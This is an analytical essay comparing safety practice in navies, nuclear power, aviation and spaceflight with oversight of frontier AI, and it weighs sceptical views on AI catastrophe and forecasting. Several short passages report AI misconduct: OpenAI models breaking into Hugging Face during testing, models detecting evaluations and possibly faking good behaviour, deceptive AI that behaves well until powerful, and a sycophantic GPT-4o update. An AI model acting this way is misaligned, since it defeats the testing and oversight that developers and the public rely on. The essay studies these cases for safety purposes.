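The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Navy figures quoted by Flight Safety Australia. Good habits can't account for all of that improvement. The Navy also adopted angled flight decks, which let a pilot who misses the cables fly off again without hitting parked aircraft. Jet engines became more reliable, and the Navy had fewer aircraft. The gains are not permanent, either. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the carrier Harry S. Truman lost three fighters, one of them to a missile from an American cruiser.

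The other two organisations have since had disasters. In November 2018, a worn hook on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Federal investigators then reviewed earlier flight data and counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

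Members of the school could reply that an organisation that overlooks thousands of near misses is no longer a high-reliability organisation, but this would make the theory impossible to refute, because any organisation that had a disaster would no longer count. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts offers the better defence that the units her group studied did not necessarily represent their organisations. The people who balanced PG&E's grid could have been excellent while the company neglected its towers. But a board that wants to prevent disasters needs every hazardous part of the organisation to work well, and the Berkeley studies don't show how to achieve that.

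Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both this school and Perrow's. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable part does what its designers intended, so it will consistently cause harm if they intended the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about AI, where developers often test whether a model meets its specification and treat passing as evidence that the whole system is safe.

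### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has the most impressive record of any remedy. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew then couldn't force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up that year, covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface if water gets in. For those parts, the Navy demands "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound doesn't count. If the record for a part is missing, the Navy treats the part as unsafe until somebody produces one or redoes the work.

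SUBSAFE also divides authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has approved. A third group checks that both have followed the rules. Regular staff training includes the story of the Thresher, so that people born long after 1963 know why the rules exist.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full SUBSAFE certification. In 2005 the San Francisco, a certified submarine, hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

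The comparison makes SUBSAFE look a little better than it should. Many of the 16 losses involved primitive early submarines. Of the three after 1945, one followed a battery explosion and another a collision, causes SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. If the Thresher is the only relevant loss in those 18 years, then at that rate the Navy might have expected three or four more in the 63 years since, with about a 3 percent chance of none. But a rate based on one sinking is very uncertain, and submarines also improved in other ways. Nobody has established what sank the Scorpion, so its loss isn't clear evidence for the programme either.

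Strict record-keeping also depends on honest people. A metallurgist at a foundry that supplied steel castings for submarine hulls falsified strength and toughness tests for about three decades. Navy checks missed this for years before the foundry discovered it in 2017.

### Remedies in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

Other industries have also changed their oversight after accidents. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977 without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

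Later in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. It grades the plant and shows the results to the heads of the other companies, which makes poor safety embarrassing long before an accident. Insurers use the grades when setting premiums. The companies accept the scrutiny because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

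Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after INPO began work, and American plants' output rose from less than 60 percent of its potential in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s. These trends alone don't show that INPO caused the improvement, because every American plant joined, leaving no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the new owners who bought many plants in the 1990s had strong financial reasons to keep them running. INPO's system still missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a metal lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

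Aviation's confidential reporting system also grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

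The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. People have sent in more than two million reports, which is good evidence that these protections overcame their fear of reporting.

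It is harder to show that ASRS prevented crashes. After the 1974 accident the government also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the following decades, but the alarm, better training and later collision-avoidance equipment all contributed. Analysts also cannot use the reports to measure how common a danger is, because filing is voluntary.

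The Columbia accident investigation board recommended that NASA move control of technical requirements and waivers from shuttle managers to an independent technical authority, partly modelled on SUBSAFE. NASA created one, then reorganised it within a couple of years. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally declined to approve a launch because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if debris damaged the shuttle.

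The dissent reached NASA's top officials and went on the record, which had not happened before the Challenger disaster. Independence made the decision better informed but did not give the dissenters a veto, and the launch went ahead. The shuttle then flew safely until its retirement, but this is weak evidence that safety had improved, because NASA flew only 22 missions after Columbia. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67 percent.

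Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees who disagree with a decision can file a formal "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager must then answer in writing, and the employee can appeal. In 2013, a former resident inspector at Diablo Canyon used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The commission considered the argument and rejected it.

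That case shows that an inspector can raise a warning, but it is hard to tell whether a rejected warning was right. If no disaster follows, the inspector may have been wrong, or the plant may not have had a large earthquake. Good evidence would have to come from warnings that changed a decision and that later tests or inspections confirmed.

SUBSAFE, INPO, ASRS and NASA's technical authority were all set up after disasters, so they are better evidence that organisations can avoid repeating a disaster than that they can prevent the first one. The best counterexample is the Navy's programme for nuclear-powered ships. Its founder, Hyman Rickover, insisted on strict training, central technical control and conservative designs before the programme had suffered any reactor accident. The Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident. However, Rickover settled on one basic type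 of reactor early and kept to it.

### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the Berkeley school's theory against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War because it seemed likely to support the school. The Air Force's bomber and missile crews had money, discipline and constant training, and their leaders understood what an accident would mean. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Evidence that even these crews had come close to disaster in the ways Perrow described would count heavily against the school.

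He found many such cases in declassified records, several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing headlights to stop them. A few days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of exactly such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

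Backup systems sometimes created new dangers. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. It was watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. If the bomber had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

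Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. His study doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides can interpret the same near-accident differently. Perrow's supporters see the runway incident as showing that faults combine in ways nobody foresees. The Berkeley school can point to the officer in the car, who improvised a recovery just as a good carrier crew would. La Porte also objected that his group had never promised permanent safety.

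An organisation's record of learning from near-accidents is more informative, since both sides agree that a well-run organisation should learn from them. Sagan found that fear of blame and loyalty to the organisation often hindered this learning. In 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker over Spain. The Air Force cut back its flights with armed bombers but ended them only after the Thule crash two years later.

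### OpenAI's case for learning through release

OpenAI has relied on a different method, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, observes how people use and misuse it, corrects the faults it finds, and applies the lessons to the next model. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AI with general human abilities to arrive in a single leap, which would have justified extreme caution with early systems. The company now expects many smaller steps, and so believes the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt, whereas a company that holds its models back may surprise everyone with a much bigger jump later.

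An OpenAI release in April 2025 illustrates both sides of the case. The company released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The update had done well in the company's tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. After users complained, OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company corrected the fault quickly, but only after the public had been exposed to it, and it had given its test scores more weight than its testers' unease.

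High-reliability organisations try to learn from small mistakes. The ones that La Porte and Consolini studied can't use trial and error for their worst hazards, because the harm from a mid-air collision or a meltdown far outweighs anything they could learn from it.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned over this issue. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in an *Atlantic* essay, which Reuters covered on 4 October in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson argued that trial and error guarantees periodic failures, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay. He also argued that the stakes of those failures rise as models become more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level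 Safeguards* (2026).

Some illustrative figures show why the second point matters more. Suppose a company makes ten releases a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, so it can expect one serious failure every two years. If one serious failure in a hundred is irreversible, the chance of an irreversible failure within ten years is about 5 percent. If more capable models raise that share to one in ten, the chance is about 40 percent, even though serious failures are no more frequent.

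Robinson also thought that OpenAI lacked people who knew how to work any other way. 华尔街见闻 reports that in three and a half years there he had, to his knowledge, never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running reactors without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without a crash. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear plants and airports, so that a single human mistake could not lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

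OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson told Reuters. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin notes that OpenAI had in fact held back a model that same week, cancelling its launch after it failed safety tests.

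The reply in effect concedes part of Robinson's argument, because a company that holds models back until it can manage them is no longer relying on release to reveal their faults. The reply doesn't address his point about staff. One employee's acquaintances are weak evidence of who works at a large company, but OpenAI could easily answer him by saying how many people it employs from high-hazard industries and what authority they have. Iterative deployment also offers no protection before release, and OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

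### Whistleblower law, risk culture and audits

Lawmakers and researchers are now trying to bring some of these remedies to AI. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform directors every quarter.

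In a dispute over retaliation, once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is substantial, but it may not cover an engineer outside the safety team, and the list of recipients for protected reports omits independent evaluators such as METR. The reasonable-cause standard also suits someone who has found a definite danger better than someone who only doubts that a test could have detected one. A pilot, by contrast, can report a small mistake to ASRS without alleging that anyone is in danger.

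The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, covers everyday conduct in more detail. Its measure on risk culture lists signs that the culture is healthy: leaders explain the company's safety framework, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and people who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives. Other signs are that employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on the reports it receives.

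The surveys are the most useful item, since they could reveal that people are keeping quiet about their concerns, which minutes and safety reports wouldn't show. But a company that designs and scores its own survey can easily get a reassuring result. Surveys also can't detect when people are less worried than they should be.

Third-party audits could look for both failures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and read governance records as well as test models. They would review matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, periodically and again after major releases or serious incidents. Each finding would lapse once the conditions behind it changed.

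The proposal resembles INPO's inspections, but INPO's inspectors largely come from plants that would suffer from an accident at another plant. AI auditors would be outside firms, whose main temptation is to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, research into other ways of paying auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They model this body on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

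Changing how auditors are paid has better evidence behind it than most remedies for accidents. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

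This result counts against the Illinois audit law, which lets developers choose and pay their auditors. But it applies only partly to AI. A pollution auditor measures smoke against a fixed limit, and a second auditor can repeat the measurement, while AI auditors have no comparable way to measure many of the worst dangers. Kroll and colleagues count audits that focus on models among the industry's "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would answer some of that criticism, but they have not yet been shown to prevent accidents.

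### Stable technology and frequent feedback

High-reliability organisations developed their methods in conditions that AI developers mostly lack.

| | Carrier or control room | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | A bad landing or a conflict between aircraft is visible within seconds. | A model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. |
| **Repetition** | Crews practise the same manoeuvres thousands of times. | A new model can have abilities that earlier ones lacked. |
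| **Known hazards** | Staff can study decades of accident reports. | The worst accidents have never happened. |
| **Pace** | Navies and aviation agencies test new equipment for years. | Companies release new models several times a year. |

Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's warning in the essay that models are also getting better at detecting when somebody is testing them. A carrier pilot can't fake a good landing, even knowing that colleagues grade every one, but an AI model that recognises a test might be able to fake good behaviour. More practice would then make the developer more confident without making the model safer.

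Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too novel for established safety methods. They recommend senior safety posts, serious self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually look for flaws. These measures depend on how people treat one another and very little on how a technology works. The carriers partly support their argument, because crews stayed reliable even though half their officers left each year. High staff turnover at AI companies therefore does not excuse poor safety. However, the carriers' task stayed the same, and new officers could learn it from people who had done it for years.

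SUBSAFE works because the Navy knew which hazard it wanted to prevent and could test every part that mattered. Some hazards at AI companies can be identified and tested for in the same way. Before a risky test, a developer could require verifiable evidence that the test environment has no route to the internet, that monitoring is running, and that somebody on duty can stop the model. The test would not start if any of this evidence were missing. The developer could make these checks without a theory of how the model thinks. Frequent drills would give staff the practice that carrier crews get.

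Nobody yet has a comparable test of whether a capable model will behave safely when it believes no one is watching. Robinson wanted companies to develop the science of such testing before building much more powerful systems, according to 华尔街见闻. Until they do, a developer could run its test environments as strictly as the Navy builds submarines and still not know whether the model was safe to release.

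## The view that the worry is overdone

The explanations so far all assume that rare disasters get too little attention. Some political scientists, legal scholars and computer scientists doubt this. They argue that precautions can also do harm, and that a government that acts on frightening stories or unfounded probabilities may leave people less safe.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers before they do damage, with resilience, in which people deal with harms as they appear and learn from them. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his phrase for the alternative to trial and error, "trial without error", and gives the example of forbidding a drug until someone has proved it safe.

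Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better. People can't foresee most dangers, and a society that demanded a guarantee against error before every trial could never try anything new. Precautions can also backfire. In an example from the website Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers replace it with one that people know much less about.

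A made-up example shows when resilience does more good than prevention. Suppose a government faces 100 equally likely and equally bad disasters, one of which will happen, and has $1 billion to spend. Preventing any one of them costs $100 million, so the government can prevent ten and has a 10 percent chance of stopping the one that would have happened. If spending the same money on hospitals and emergency supplies would cut the damage from any disaster by 30 percent, resilience does three times as much good on average. But if one of the 100 would kill nearly everyone, hospitals would do little against it, and preventing it could do more good than everything else combined.

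Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He thought anticipation worked best when people could predict a danger and knew how to counter it. Rare catastrophes fit this rule badly because they are hard both to predict and to recover from. His argument is strong against costly precautions for moderate hazards, but much weaker against precautions for irreversible ones.

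### Scares that feed on themselves

Public alarm often determines which dangers a government tries to anticipate. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a minor risk can come to dominate policy. People tend to think a danger is more likely if they can easily recall an example. A vivid story gets people talking about a danger, and the talk makes it easier to recall. Some people believe in the danger because others seem to, and some who privately doubt it go along to avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

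One of their cases was Alar, a chemical that American growers used on apples. In February 1989, the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling it for use on food. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the risk was much lower than campaigners claimed, although it had already announced plans to ban Alar.

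Pluralistic ignorance can also exaggerate a danger, if people hide their doubts about it rather than their fears. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public demands for new rules, and to give the public an accessible scientific database on risks. They accepted that a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a real problem, so a fear that spreads through one isn't necessarily exaggerated.

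### Why drug regulators delay

Regulators can have their own reasons to be too cautious. Economists often cite as an example the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

| | The drug is good | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The FDA approves it** | Patients benefit, but few of them thank the FDA. | Victims and their families blame the FDA, and Congress holds hearings. |
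| **The FDA delays it** | Some patients die for lack of the drug, but nobody can say which ones. | The FDA gets credit for protecting the public. |

Suppose a new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year and a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people. An official who would be blamed for deaths from the drug, but not for deaths from delay, has a 10 percent chance of disgrace if they approve it and none if they delay it. Delay is therefore the safest choice for the official, even though approval would save 800 lives on average.

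The FDA's history gives this account some support. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, became a national hero for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a stricter law, passed after thalidomide, had more than halved the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. Critics disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

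The asymmetry weakens when people harmed by delay can speak up. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to approval.

### Caution after visible harm

Drug regulators' caution doesn't refute the claim that overseers neglect rare catastrophes, because American drug law was a response to disasters. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety. Drug regulators know what a failure looks like and can expect to face another during their careers, whereas an official guarding against a disaster that has never happened will probably leave office without seeing one. Overseers could therefore be too cautious about familiar, visible harms and too lax about unprecedented ones.

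The Boeing 737 MAX doesn't fit this pattern, because the FAA kept the aircraft flying after its first fatal crash. Two other differences between the agencies may explain why. Many people harmed by a drug's delay never learn that it could have saved them, whereas Boeing and the airlines would have complained at once about a grounding. A drug company also has to show that its product is safe before selling it, but the FAA had already certified the MAX and needed a reason to ground it.

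On both counts, AI's overseers resemble the FAA more than the FDA. A delayed release costs an identifiable company money, and no American state makes developers get approval before releasing a model. But AI catastrophe is unusual among unprecedented disasters because films and novels have made it easy to imagine. Fear could therefore spread before any accident, and the public might press overseers to be cautious.

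### Probabilities without a foundation

Arguments for precaution against AI catastrophe often start from an estimate of how likely it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all of them fail for extinction caused by AI.

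Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these are little help in estimating whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also have no theory of AI comparable to the one that lets astronomers estimate the risk from huge asteroids without having seen one hit the Earth. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency.

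Forecasters might instead ask people to trust their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting extinction. They add that even a very long record would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

Two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so their forecast for a one-in-a-million risk would be 10,000 times too high. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those the second forecaster loses very little, because saying 1 percent about something that doesn't happen is nearly right. The Brier score, a common scoring method, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so the penalty is only 0.0001. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to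 be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. With the logarithmic score, another method, the judge would need about a hundred million.

The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the people who make these forecasts are unusually worried to begin with, and that in some circles a high estimate has become a way to show commitment.

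The scoring argument is sound, but it also applies to forecasters who put the risk of extinction far too low, since nobody would survive an extinction to score them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

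They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. The objection is fair. Without reliable probabilities, neither governments nor opponents of a restriction can show whether it would do more good than harm. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof, which is a political question that better forecasting can't settle.

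### AI as a normal technology

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a broader alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society as earlier powerful technologies did, with people and institutions controlling how they use it. They don't mean that AI is mundane or predictable, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

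The original essay calls an AI catastrophe caused by a system pursuing the wrong goal a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to remove it.

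Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate their doubts with a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never be given important work. An AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly with the help of AI.

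Their policy advice resembles Wildavsky's. They want governments to build resilience through measures that would be useful however AI turns out, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model could then cause failures everywhere at once. They concede that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

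The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe, disputes that governments can set aside "speculative" risks. The asteroid comparison supports the group's objection. Astronomers kept tracking YR4 until they could rule out an impact, and a 2 percent risk would have justified preparations if they couldn't have measured its path more precisely. Uncertainty that research can remove is a good reason to do the research quickly, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero in the meantime.

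### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed in 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which was a problem for this theory because it relied on testing to catch bad behaviour before a system could do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

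They still think most of the theory has held up. The models' misbehaviour became widely known while the models were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, which fits the expectation that dangers will grow gradually enough for people to respond. This is weaker support than it seems, because models that hid their misbehaviour well would be missing from the evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan now agree with AI safety researchers that new rules and better technical methods are urgent. They favour making companies liable for what their AI agents do and setting standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They would rather invest in ways to contain and monitor models than in training models to have the right goals. They still prefer to tackle specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, instead of treating every uncontrolled model as a potential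 catastrophe.

Their concession about basic precautions matters because they are two of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe. They still have doubts about extinction, but they have concluded that the companies' overseers were too lax. People can think some forecasters overstate the largest risk and still think companies neglect risks serious enough to need urgent action.

### Kroll and colleagues on real systems

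Kroll and colleagues hold the same two positions. They argue that organisations systematically underestimate risk, citing Challenger, Chernobyl and the 737 MAX. But they describe concern about existential risk as an organised and influential movement that ignores the lessons of safety science. They think AI safety should focus on "the real harms playing out now", especially harms to already marginalised groups.

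One of their examples is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but failed to see that their choice of measure would cause it. People discovered this harm without needing a forecast about superintelligence.

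In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) makes a more political version of the complaint, arguing that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and military AI while technology executives grow rich. Researchers have tested in experiments whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention in this way.

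The method that Kroll and colleagues recommend can cover catastrophe. It comes from Nancy Leveson, who thinks engineers usually can't know the probability of an accident in a complex system. Her method starts with a list of losses that people want to avoid. Analysts work backwards to the conditions that could produce each loss, then redesign the system to remove or control those conditions. A developer could put mass death on the list and ask which failures in its existing test systems could contribute to it. This would answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to made-up probabilities, and would keep attention on real systems, as Kroll and colleagues want. The method would be least useful for a future AI whose design nobody yet knows.

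### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most thorough attempt to settle the disagreement about probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over several months they estimated the chance of various disasters, read one another's reasoning and tried to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor give these results for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

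| | Lower quarter of estimates, up to | Median | Upper quarter, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The debate did little to narrow the gap, and the organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

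The failure to agree supports the claim that these numbers rest on little shared evidence, but it doesn't show that the lower numbers are closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who had to rely on one group should choose the superforecasters, because training in forecasting has generally been more useful than expertise in a subject. They warned that even the superforecasters' estimates might be far too high.

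Opinions differ at least as widely in 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker was sceptical of such scenarios in a 2018 book, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he explains why he still is. When Alexander challenged him to a public debate for money, Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. The tournament gives some support to his view of debates.

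### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of harm

Forecasts about the pace of AI progress are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

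| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
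| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems.

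These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for preferring superforecasters to AI experts, because the AI experts have been more accurate on this subject. But the forecasts Todd scored were about abilities, money and use, not harm. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right, so an ability can arrive decades early without changing the world as quickly as people feared.

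The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives. Suppose a superforecaster had put these at 50 percent and 0.76 percent, which gives the tournament's median of 0.38 percent. If recent progress convinces the superforecaster that powerful AI is certain to arrive, the estimate doubles to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3 percent. Faster progress alone could raise the estimate to 3 percent only if the superforecaster had originally given powerful AI less than about a 13 percent chance of arriving.

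In practice the two parts of the estimate are connected, because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards and pass laws. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the pace should reconsider the danger too. Todd's scores don't include the evidence needed to decide how far to raise the estimate, such as how highly capable models behave when they can try to escape control, and whether companies' safeguards stop them.

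## What a record without disasters shows

Forecasters disagree about AI catastrophe partly because they have little evidence. An overseer who distrusts their numbers may prefer to rely on the technology's record of years of use without a catastrophe. NASA's managers reasoned in much the same way about the space shuttle. We can use statistics to estimate how much reassurance such a record gives, and for rare catastrophes it is usually very little.

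### Twenty-four safe flights

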